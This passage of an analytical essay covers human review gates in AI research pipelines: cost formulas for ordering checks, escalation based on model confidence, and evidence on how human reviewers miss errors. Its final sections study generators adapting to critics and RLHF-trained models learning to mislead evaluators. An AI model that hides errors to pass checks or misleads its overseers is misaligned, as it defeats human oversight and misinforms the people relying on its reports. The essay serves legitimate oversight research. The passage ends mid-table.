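Suppose a cheap gate catches 60 percent of faulty drafts at a cost of 1, and an expensive gate catches 90 percent at a cost of 3. A draft that one gate rejects doesn't go on to the next. If the cheap gate runs first, every faulty draft costs 1, and the 40 percent that it misses cost another 3:

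1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2

If the expensive gate runs first, the cost is

3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1

The cheap gate's ratio is 0.6 and the expensive gate's is 0.3, so the rule correctly puts the cheap one first. The order does not affect how many errors escape. If the gates err independently, 4 percent of faulty drafts (0.4 × 0.1) get past both.

The saving is smaller when most drafts are sound, because a sound draft goes through both gates in either order, at a cost of 4 assuming no false alarms. If 30 of every 100 drafts are faulty, the average cost is 3.46 with the cheap gate first and 3.73 with it second, a saving of 7 percent. On faulty drafts alone, the saving is 29 percent.

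A more serious problem is that the rule ignores false alarms. A gate that rejects every draft has a detection rate of 100 percent. If it costs 1, its ratio is higher than either of the other two, so the rule puts it first. It would then save the whole cost of the later gates, but only because no draft would reach them. The rule is safe only when false alarms are rare or designers count the cost of stopping sound work.

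Detection rates are also hard to obtain. *Autonomous Research Pipelines* estimates a rate of 0.62 for its idea review, 0.90 for its scorer and 0.75 for its simulated referee, but each figure equals the share of drafts that the gate did not pass. A rejection rate equals a detection rate only if every draft was faulty, which nobody established. The paper rates costs only as low, medium or high. On these numbers the scorer has a higher ratio than the mathematics audit (0.90 against 0.72), so it should run first, but the paper approves the existing order, which puts the audit first.

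A person usually has the lowest ratio, because a person's time costs more. If the official also catches 90 percent of faults but costs 30, the ratio is 0.03, and the official should read last. *Adrasteia*, another workflow for economic theory, similarly lists human adjudication after internal verification and revision. The d/c rule suits several checks on one finished draft, while the late-reversal rule brings people in early for choices that the rest of the draft depends on. The d/c rule assumes that the gates can run in any order. They can't in a staged pipeline, because nobody can check a proof before it exists, and producing it costs money too.

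### When another AI revision is worth less than human review

A pipeline can keep revising a draft for a few dollars a round, so it needs a way to decide when to stop. *Autonomous Research Pipelines* gives this condition for calling a person:

p × ΔV − c < d_H × V − c_H

The left side is the net value of one more AI revision, where p is the chance that it improves the draft, ΔV is the value of an improvement and c is the cost of the revision. The right side is the net value of human review, where d_H is the reviewer's detection rate, V is the value of a correct output and c_H is the cost of the review.

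Suppose another revision costs $2 and has a 10 percent chance of an improvement worth $300. Its expected net value is $28. If the official catches 80 percent of faults, a correct report is worth $1,000 and the review costs $200, the review's expected net value is $600, so the pipeline should call the official.

As written, however, the right side is $600 no matter how likely the draft is to be faulty. Review can catch a fault only if there is one, so the detection term should be multiplied by the probability that the draft is faulty. If that probability is 30 percent, human review is worth $40 (0.3 × 0.8 × $1,000 − $200), more than the $28 from another revision. At 20 percent, human review loses $40, and another revision is the better choice.

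The condition also compares options only for the next step. At $2 a round, a team might run another revision and still call the official afterwards. The paper acknowledges that a full calculation would include the value of keeping later options open.

Measuring improvement is the hardest part when there is no correctness signal. The finance pipeline relies on its AI scorer, which gave scores of 63, 65 and 69 in one run. The paper calls these gains diminishing, although the second gain was twice the first. In the other run, scores on the first problem stayed between 53 and 60 across very different approaches. The pipeline spent nearly four hours on that problem before it switched to another, where it scored 63 after 72 minutes.

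Rising scores may not mean better work either. In the first version of HLER, the AI reviewer's average score rose by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale after the first revision and another 0.4 by the final draft. Zhu and Wang caution that the reviewer ran on the same model as the writer. A score can level off because the draft has stopped improving or because the reviewer can't detect the remaining faults. A person would be most useful in the second case, but the score alone wouldn't show which case applies.

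Fixed retry limits avoid this estimation. For example, the finance pipeline abandons a version of a theory after three failed mathematics audits. The limits are crude because they allow the same number of attempts whether a draft is improving quickly or not at all. None of them triggers human review; they end the work, send it back to an earlier stage or force it onwards. The two runs therefore don't show whether human review at that point would have helped.

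### When the AI is unsure

The last rule would save the most human time if it worked, because the official would see only doubtful cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive how doubtful a case must be. If an agent has a probability p of being right and a mistake costs c_w, acting without review costs (1 − p)c_w on average. Asking a person costs c_l in labour. The agent should ask when

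p < 1 − c_l / c_w

If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75 percent. If a misleading minimum-wage report would cost $5,000 and a review costs $200, the threshold is 96 percent.

This calculation assumes that the official's answer is always correct. If the official gets 10 percent of the referred cases wrong, each referral costs another $500 on average, and the threshold falls to 86 percent. The calculation also requires a price for mistakes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets one for content moderation by estimating how much business a company loses when undetected errors drive customers away. The harm from a misleading wage report is much harder to price.

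The formula works only if the agent's estimate of its own accuracy is roughly right. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 20 points and uses a 75 percent threshold asks for help only when its true accuracy is below 55 percent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or whether readers would consider a comment toxic. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it asked for help. The models were overconfident in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average inferred confidence ranged from 76 to 97 percent, while their accuracy ranged from 75 to 80 percent.

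A model's confidence can look reliable on average and still be far off in some cases. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80 percent on average, close to the actual 78 percent, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated itself by as much as 27 points on some toxic comments.

Even when the researchers told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, the models differed in how readily they referred decisions to a person. GPT-5-mini referred half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53 percent, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91 percent. Changing the model can therefore change the official's workload even if accuracy stays the same.

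Instructions helped somewhat. When a mistake cost four times as much as a review, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 64.7 percent of the time, and 87.1 percent when the researchers told it the cost ratio and gave it more reasoning effort. They also trained a small Qwen model to write out the cost calculation, and it chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision left out of its training. But it had to be told the likely accuracy, a figure nobody has for an economic argument. Without that figure, it made one up, and its success rate fell to about 84 percent.

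Human decisions on similar cases can provide a better measure of confidence. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues tried this in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (2026), using the records of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. GPT-5-mini had to decide whether each change of drugs began a new line of treatment or continued the old one. The answer often depends on a doctor's intention, which the records may not state.

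Their method groups similar changes and counts how often clinicians overturned the model's decisions in each group. It estimates the chance that the next decision is wrong as

(e + 4π) / (n + 4)

where n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, e is how many they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently they treat that kind of change. With a starting estimate of 50 percent and 2 reversals in 16 reviews, the chance of error is 4/20, or 20 percent. The method then multiplies the chances that each decision about a patient is right, and clinicians review the patients with the lowest results first.

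In simulations, using the model's stated confidence to choose which patients to review first reduced clinicians' work, and using the record of human decisions reduced it further. To bring the share of patients with an uncorrected error down to 5 percent, clinicians had to review 81.9 percent of patients in random order, 62.2 percent when the model's confidence set the order, and 44.6 percent when the record of human decisions did. A perfect ordering, with every wrong case first, would have required reviewing 29.8 percent.

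The record worked because the same situations kept recurring. Switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6 percent of changes but only 5.4 percent of the model's errors, while changes involving transplants made up 8.7 percent of the total and 34 percent of errors. An office that produces hundreds of wage reports could similarly log which comparison groups economists reject, but an official with one unusual report has no such history.

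*Pinocchio* (2026) also reports that people who read the least confident answers first still had to examine 79 percent of responses to bring a system to 95 percent accuracy. In another arrangement, the system delivered its most confident answers, 35 to 43 percent of the total, without review. Of these delivered answers, 10 to 12 percent were wrong. They accounted for only 9 percent of all errors because errors were so common overall. The figures imply that roughly half of all responses were wrong.

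A shared blind spot is especially dangerous under this rule. If the generator and every critic consider the neighbouring states a natural comparison, no agent flags a doubt and the official never sees the report. When people review only doubtful cases, they also don't learn how often the confident ones are wrong. A team can estimate this by also sending a person a random sample of confident outputs.

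Designers can avoid relying on confidence alone by combining rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a formula in which an agent calls in a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a budget. High confidence therefore never exempts an irreversible or over-budget action from review. For the minimum-wage report, the comparison states and the release would always need the official's approval, and the official would see other choices only when the agent or a critic was unsure.

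### The HLER attention formula

These rules concern when to call a person. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu and colleagues also ask how a researcher should divide oversight between a gate at one stage and general supervision of the whole project. They treat the available effort as one unit and call the share spent at the gate λ. The best share is

λ* = (1/ψ_A) ln(χnψ_A / ψ_Z)

Here, n is the number of candidate outputs the AI generates at that stage, and χ is higher when those candidates are more alike in quality. The terms ψ_A and ψ_Z are the productivity of effort at the gate and of general supervision, respectively, and ln is the natural logarithm.

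The formula follows from assumptions about the quality of the output, Q. General supervision raises quality directly. The candidates create a "coordination burden" that lowers it, and effort at the gate reduces that burden. Leaving out terms that don't depend on λ,

log Q = ψ_Z(1 − λ) − χn × e^(−ψ_A λ)

Moving a little effort to the gate loses ψ_Z in supervision and gains χnψ_A × e^(−ψ_A λ) by lowering the burden. The best share is where the loss equals the gain, and solving for λ gives the formula.

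Suppose χ = 2, n = 3, ψ_A = 3 and ψ_Z = 2. The fraction inside the logarithm is 2 × 3 × 3 / 2 = 9. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.20, and dividing by 3 gives λ* = 0.73. The researcher should therefore spend 73 percent of the effort at the gate, which reduces the burden from 6 to about 0.67. If the gate becomes more productive, with ψ_A = 4, the best share drops to 62 percent, because less effort is enough to remove most of the burden.

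Now suppose the AI produces only one candidate, effort at the gate is less productive and general supervision is more productive (χ = 2, n = 1, ψ_A = 1 and ψ_Z = 4). The fraction is 0.5, and its logarithm is negative. A share can't be less than zero, so the best choice is no gate at this stage. The formula can also give a share above 1. With the first set of values but 30 candidates, it gives 1.5, so all the effort should go to the gate.

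The main objection to this model is that more effort at the gate always reduces the burden. The reviewer never rejects a sound analysis, approves a faulty one because it reads well, or makes a good draft worse. If such harm means that each unit of gate effort also lowers log Q by 4, the loss from moving effort to the gate rises from ψ_Z to ψ_Z + 4. In the first example, the fraction inside the logarithm then falls from 9 to 3, and the best share falls from 73 to 37 percent.

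The formula is also of limited use for placing gates because it treats each stage separately, while the researcher has only one unit of effort in total. Three stages like the first example would each get 0.73 units, or 2.2 units altogether. To choose between stages, the researcher would have to compare what the same hour achieves at each.

Zhu and colleagues predict that gates improve reliability most on unfamiliar data, but the best share of effort in the formula doesn't depend on the AI's familiarity with a task either, if the other values don't change. They didn't estimate those values in practice. In their experiment, they found far fewer failures with HLER than without its restrictions, but they didn't record how long people spent at the gates, so the results can't show how much an extra hour there achieves.

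## How well human reviewers detect errors

A human gate is worth the reviewer's time only if the reviewer notices errors that the critics missed. Some of the clearest evidence on how well experts notice errors comes from medical journals, where researchers planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the referees reported.

### What referees found in flawed papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the BMJ, a medical journal, was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. In the editorial *Peer review*, the BMJ's editor, Smith (1997), reported that nobody found more than five and 16 percent found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from some reviewers nor requiring some to sign their reports changed how many errors they found.

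Reviewers in this experiment noticed a given weakness about a quarter of the time, but 84 percent of them noticed at least one. A reviewer who only has to recognise a bad draft is therefore much more likely to succeed if it contains eight errors than if it contains one. In the earlier example, the critic passes 68 drafts, 12 of them faulty. If each faulty draft contains a single error and the official notices a quarter of them, the official catches three faulty drafts and releases nine. The chance that a released report is faulty drops only from 18 percent to 14 percent, even if the official never rejects a sound draft. Three such reviewers working independently would still miss 42 percent of the errors.

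A larger trial produced similar numbers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not reject it.

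These counts may understate what reviewers notice, since someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. But that can't explain the results for reviewers who didn't reject the papers, who found fewer errors than those who did. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) reports that reviewers in a BMJ training trial spent nearly two hours on a paper, so haste is not an obvious explanation either.

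Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which summarises ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, rates this result as low certainty. ASAPbio, which works on reforms to scientific publishing, notes that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so some of the gain may have come with more false alarms.

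The best AI critic in Litvak's test found a larger share of errors than the two or three out of nine that human reviewers found. But the papers and errors were different, and the critic made about 50 comments on each paper. A referee who made that many comments would probably also mention more of the planted errors.

### References that nobody looked up

Experts need skill and time to recognize that a trial's design is biased. Anyone can find out with a quick search that a cited paper doesn't exist, yet references to nonexistent papers also get past peer review.

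GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, listed 100 invented citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) then checked the proceedings of several conferences against bibliographic databases and the web. It counted only citations to works that don't exist or whose listed authors are substantially wrong, and ignored slips such as a wrong year. About one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at the security conference USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two likely invented citations. Some award-winning papers also contained likely invented citations.

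*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure for eight AI and security venues. It counts only untraceable titles, each confirmed by hand. On average, 0.89 percent of papers from 2020 to 2024 contained an invalid citation, compared with 1.61 percent of papers from 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent one. The definitions differ too much to give a single rate, but all of these papers had passed review.

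In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references with their published versions. They estimate that 85.3 percent of the invented references got past editors and referees into the published papers. The sample excludes papers that journals rejected, perhaps in some cases because of the references, so journals may catch more than about 15 percent of invented references overall.

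Reviewers who only glance at the bibliography will miss most of these fake references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes fakes that were on topic, correctly formatted and credited to real researchers. Reviewers have to look such references up to catch them, but 76.7 percent of those in Xu and colleagues' survey did not check references thoroughly, which is understandable when a paper has 30 to 50 of them. Sixteen people took about a month to check the 2,530 citations that Xu and colleagues' software had flagged. Russinovich and colleagues' automated scan of one venue cost about four cents a paper.

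An official who assumes that a referee made a check because it was easy will often be wrong. A referee may reasonably spend the time on the argument instead of checking that each reference exists, since an invented reference often has no effect on a paper's result.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

A reviewer may also give too much weight to an AI's answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Psychologists first described it in pilots.

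*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
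|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done without a suggestion, so part of each gap reflects the help they got from correct suggestions.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a similar result from a trial with an LLM. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into its advice for one group, while the comparison group had error-free advice. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower. This trial also can't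 show whether the flawed advice lowered scores or the error-free advice raised them. It does show that training in AI and freedom to ignore the system were not enough to eliminate the difference.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below its baseline. According to the review, people also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to corroborate. This is a problem for human gates, which designers need most for work of that kind. For example, an official can recompute a percentage in seconds but might need days to test another group of comparison states, and so has more reason to accept the agent's choice of states.

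### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

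In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that the volunteers had become more willing to answer "nothing there", but no worse at telling a tool from clutter. Favoring that answer is sensible when it is right 99 times in 100, but it makes searchers miss more of the tools they are looking for.

A pipeline produces the same conditions when its earlier checks work well. In the running example, 18 percent of the drafts that reach the official are faulty. A much better critic might lower that share to 1 percent, and the official would then read many drafts in a row without finding a fault.

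Better upstream work still reduces the number of errors that reviewers miss. At the volunteers' rates, searchers would miss 16 tools in 1,000 pictures if 100 of the pictures contained one, and 3 if ten did. But they would also find only 7 tools instead of 84, for the same amount of searching. The percentages may not apply to someone who reads a report for an hour instead of scanning a picture, but the change in habits seems likely to, because it depends on what the reader has come to expect.

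### Fluent prose

Referees have traditionally treated careless writing as a warning that the reasoning may be careless too. LLMs write fluently whether or not the content is right, so that warning is less useful. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency also causes automation bias, but found no clinical study that had tested this directly.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to read LLM answers to quiz questions and judge how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's own uncertainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experts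 in the subject may be less swayed by long explanations, but the official often isn't an economist.

Telling readers that an AI wrote a text doesn't help them detect its errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about the limits of human review, cites experiments in which such a label lowered the perceived accuracy of a text whether or not it was true. A reader who becomes equally suspicious of everything rejects more reports, both faulty and sound.

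### Fatigue and volume

*Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2010) measured how a day's work affects expert readers. Forty radiologists and trainees looked for fractures in 60 sets of X-rays, once before a day of clinical reading and once after it. The probability that they rated a case with a fracture as more suspicious than a case without one fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This decline was small, and these readers were very good at the task.

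Volume can matter more, because it determines how long anyone spends on each item. Naito states the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time that a proper review of one takes and C is the reviewers' available time. Two officials with 30 hours a week each can give 20 reports three hours apiece. If an agent produces 60, they can read a third of them properly or spend an hour on each, and either way more errors escape.

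Human reviewers probably miss more errors when they have less time. Patent offices give examiners fewer hours per application after promoting them. According to Naito, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) found that the same examiners then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. The examiners knew the work better after a promotion, so lack of time is the most likely cause.

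In many places, human reviewers are receiving more submissions. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted LLMs increased their output by 24 to 89 percent. Better quality may not offset this growth. If AI triples the number of applications and halves the share that are harmful, an agency with an unchanged detection rate approves 50 percent more harmful ones. Hiring helps only temporarily if growth continues. In Naito's model, an office whose workload grows by 30 percent a year gains 2.6 years by doubling its capacity. Naito hasn't calibrated the model to any real office, and the formula treats all reviews as equally demanding, so the numbers are only illustrative.

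### People and AI on the same task

The experiments so far show that people overlook errors, but not whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

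Results varied widely around the average. Where people alone did better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI alone did better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. People who know the subject better are presumably also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Combinations did worse than the better of the two alone in tasks that required a decision, such as a diagnosis, and did significantly better in tasks that required creating something, such as a text.

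Most of these experiments predate today's LLMs. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) summarises later trials with physicians, which had mixed results. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning about written cases, although the model did well by itself. In a later trial, GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks. Other work suggests larger benefits when physicians also receive training in AI.

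People should not stay out of a task just because the AI is better at it. Suppose the agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95 percent of the time and the official 80 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23 questions in 100, and the agent will be right on 19 of those. An official who has to choose between the two answers should therefore accept the agent's every time. This gives the best average accuracy, 95 percent, but the official never catches an error.

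But those 23 disagreements include four of the agent's five errors. If the official investigates each disagreement and finds the truth, 99 answers in 100 will be right. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people could only choose between their own answer and the AI's. At a gate, the official can also send the work back or ask an economist. Doing either takes time, and it works only if the official's opinion is independent of the agent's, which is unlikely once the official has read the agent's report.

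### Knowledge, responsibility and blame

The best argument for a human gate is that people know things that nobody wrote down for the model. The official may remember that a neighbouring state changed how it counts part-time workers, or that a restaurant chain moved its payroll office across the border. An agent that has only the published data can't discover either fact by reading more carefully. Biswas and colleagues report that about half of the committee members surveyed at AAAI-26 thought the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 14 percent disagreed.

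Readers who have local knowledge may not use it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about the context of a study. A gate uses local knowledge best when it includes a direct question, such as "What happened in these states that the data would not show?" The official can answer that without finding any fault in the report.

A person can also be held accountable for a decision. The legislature can question the official about the report and dismiss them for approving careless work, which gives them a reason to read it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and address anomalies.

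Critics reply that a signature can move the blame to a person without giving that person any control. The anthropologist Elish (2019) introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, she argues, the human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. An official would be in this position if they had ten minutes to approve a report whose calculations only the agent had seen.

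*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms because a human check gives a false sense of security. He wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review, before they use an algorithm.

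Lawyers risk sanctions for citing cases that don't exist, but that threat clearly doesn't make all of them check their citations. Naito lists a growing number of rulings about AI-invented precedents in court filings. In one dispute, neither the lawyer who filed the invented cases nor the trial judge caught them, and the judge's order relied on them until an appeal court overturned it. Fear of sanctions probably made some lawyers check, but these rulings don't show how many caught invented cases in time.

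Green's argument is strongest against policies that require human review without specifying the conditions under which a reviewer can help. It is weaker against a gate where the official has enough time, can see the data and has the power to refuse, because the official then has control over the decision they are responsible for. Green is right that the organisation should still have to test whether that official detects errors before it relies on the gate.

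### What improves detection

Changing the reviewers' task has worked better than asking them to be careful, which achieves little. Cochrane reports that emails reminding referees to use a reporting checklist raised the completeness of published papers by 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's suggestions, with 199 participants. One made people commit to a judgement before they saw the AI's, and another made them wait for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. An organisation that chooses review software by user satisfaction may therefore choose a less effective product.

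The official could apply this by writing down which comparison states they would use, and why, before opening the agent's report. If the agent chose different states, the official has a specific disagreement to investigate. Choosing first also preserves some of the independence that the earlier calculation assumed, although an official without a background in economics may not have a useful opinion to write down.

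Evidence that a reader can check quickly also helps, but an explanation that only adds text may not. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking an answer easier than solving the maze. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that physicians given a misleading LLM answer did no better after they saw the model's reasoning. They often rated these answers as neutral or poor, which suggests that some of them sensed a problem but didn't know what to answer instead.

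This is a reason to place the source passage next to each factual claim in the minimum-wage report, and a plot of earlier restaurant growth next to the choice of states. The official can judge both in a minute. The official couldn't tell from either that the agent tried five groups of states and reported one, so the pipeline should also show its log of attempts.

Reviewers tend to miss errors when errors are rare, and planting some can help. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which gives screeners something to find and shows supervisors who misses it. In 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, a short burst of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback made volunteers more cautious, and they stayed that way for a while when targets became rare again. Several other attempts to make them more cautious failed.

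A team can do the same with its reports, which also lets it measure how many errors the official catches. If it plants 20 errors over several months and the official catches 12, the estimated detection rate is 60 percent, with a plausible range of 36 to 81 percent. That range is wide, but without a test the team would have no estimate. The planted errors must resemble the generator's own, for the same reason as in tests of AI critics, and someone has to keep a list of them so that they can all be removed before a report is released.

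## How outputs come to pass checks without being right

An official who catches 60 percent of planted errors may catch far fewer of the errors that reach the gate. Earlier checks remove easy errors and leave hard ones, which is *selection*. Selection changes only which errors are left, but two other processes change what the generator writes. In *adaptation*, the generator may revise its draft until the critic reports no more problems. In *training*, developers train models on people's approval, which can teach a model to write answers that people accept whether or not they are right.

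### Selection

Suppose a batch of wage reports contains 30 errors. Twenty are easy to find, such as a figure that contradicts a table, and ten are hard, such as a poor choice of comparison states. A critic catches 90 percent of the easy errors and 20 percent of the hard ones. Someone corrects the errors it finds, and an identical critic reads the corrected reports.

| | Easy | Hard | Total | Share caught |
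|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at the start | 20 | 10 | 30 | |
| First critic catches | 18 | 2 | 20 | 67% |
| Second critic catches | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Errors left | 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 | |

The detection rate halves even though the second critic is as good as the first and the generator has done nothing to avoid either. A drop in detection from one gate to the next therefore doesn't prove that the generator has adapted.

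Selection also affects which second critic a team should choose. A critic that catches 30 percent of easy errors but 60 percent of hard ones would find 12 errors in the original batch, compared with 20 for the first critic. In the corrected batch, it would find 5.4, compared with 3.4. A team that tests both critics on unchecked reports would therefore pick the wrong one for the second gate.

Repeated attempts also let faulty drafts through. If a critic catches a faulty draft 60 percent of the time and the generator submits the same draft up to three times, the draft has a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.6³) of passing, assuming each reading is independent. A critic that repeats its objections would let fewer through, and a pipeline can help by keeping each objection open until someone resolves it.

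### Adaptation within a run

When a critic objects that the report doesn't justify its comparison states, the generator can choose better states or add a paragraph defending the ones it has. The critic may drop the objection either way. A revised draft usually reads better too, but that is little evidence that it is right. In Koren's comparison, the most polished document was the one without an outside check.

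*Autonomous Research Pipelines* treats adaptation as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The paper argues that a generator whose instructions describe a gate will make fewer of the errors the gate catches and more of those it misses.

Criticism also removes real errors, such as the false claim about nutrition labels in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Removing an easy error is an improvement even if the critic then catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. The table below shows what the critic from the earlier example would catch if the generator first revised the batch in different ways.

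| What revision does to the 20 easy errors | Errors in the revised batch | Share caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 67% | 10 |
| Corrects 10 | 20 | 55% | 9 |
| Corrects 15 and makes 5 hard to find | 15 | 20% | 12 |
| Makes 10 hard to find | 30 | 43% | 17 |

The detection rate falls whenever the generator revises its work, but the number of errors that reach the user can fall or rise. If the generator corrects 15 of 30 errors but makes five of the rest hard to find, more errors reach the user than if it had not revised. *Autonomous Research Pipelines* concludes more generally that the outcome depends on whether the generator improves its work faster than it learns to pass the checks.

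The paper also gives an upper limit on how much a later gate can catch, but the formula is wrong. For two identical gates that catch 80 percent of errors overall and 60 percent of hard ones, the formula gives a limit of 20 percent for the second gate. That limit is too low, because the second gate catches 60 percent of even the hard errors.

### Which comparison would show adaptation

*Autonomous Research Pipelines* offers some evidence of adaptation from its two runs, but selection explains it equally well. Drafts from inside the pipeline rarely contained obvious mistakes by the time they reached the scorer, whereas material that a person had added from outside did, such as a welfare loss of 0.03 percent that should have been 0.064 percent. The pipeline's drafts had already been through a mathematics audit, which would have removed such mistakes. The audit also found wrong signs and stray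 working notes such as "Wait, hmm" in the proofs, which a generator skilled at writing for the audit would have avoided.

The paper suggests running the gates in reverse order and treating it as a sign of adaptation if the gate that now comes first catches different errors from before. But a mathematics audit and a simulated referee check for different things, so they would catch different errors even if the generator had not adapted to either.

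A better experiment would have one generator write two sets of reports, one with a description of the gate in its instructions and one without. Both sets would go to the same gate, with no earlier check to filter them. Experts who don't know which set a report belongs to would read every report in full and count the errors. Selection can't explain a difference between the sets, because no reports were removed from either. If the informed generator makes fewer easy errors and the same number of hard ones, knowing about the gate has improved its work. If it makes more hard errors, it may be adapting in the harmful way.

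To assess revision within a run, experts can track each error the critic flagged and record whether the next draft corrects it or still contains it in a form the critic passes. They also need to look for new errors. Without this information, rising scores from an AI reviewer, such as those in the first version of HLER, could result from fixing errors or from hiding them.

### Training on approval

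Unlike revision, which affects one draft, training affects everything a model writes afterwards. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve some wrong answers because they sound convincing, the reward model can learn to give such answers high scores too.

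Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes people worse at checking. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. For this task they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot site. In the second, the model wrote short programs. Instead of using a reward model, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

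They then hired 35 people to judge answers to the reading task and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs. Evaluators had three minutes per answer and ten per program, could see the text or run the program, and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The models barely improved at either task, but evaluators approved their outputs more often after training.

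| Task | Rise in approval, all outputs | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
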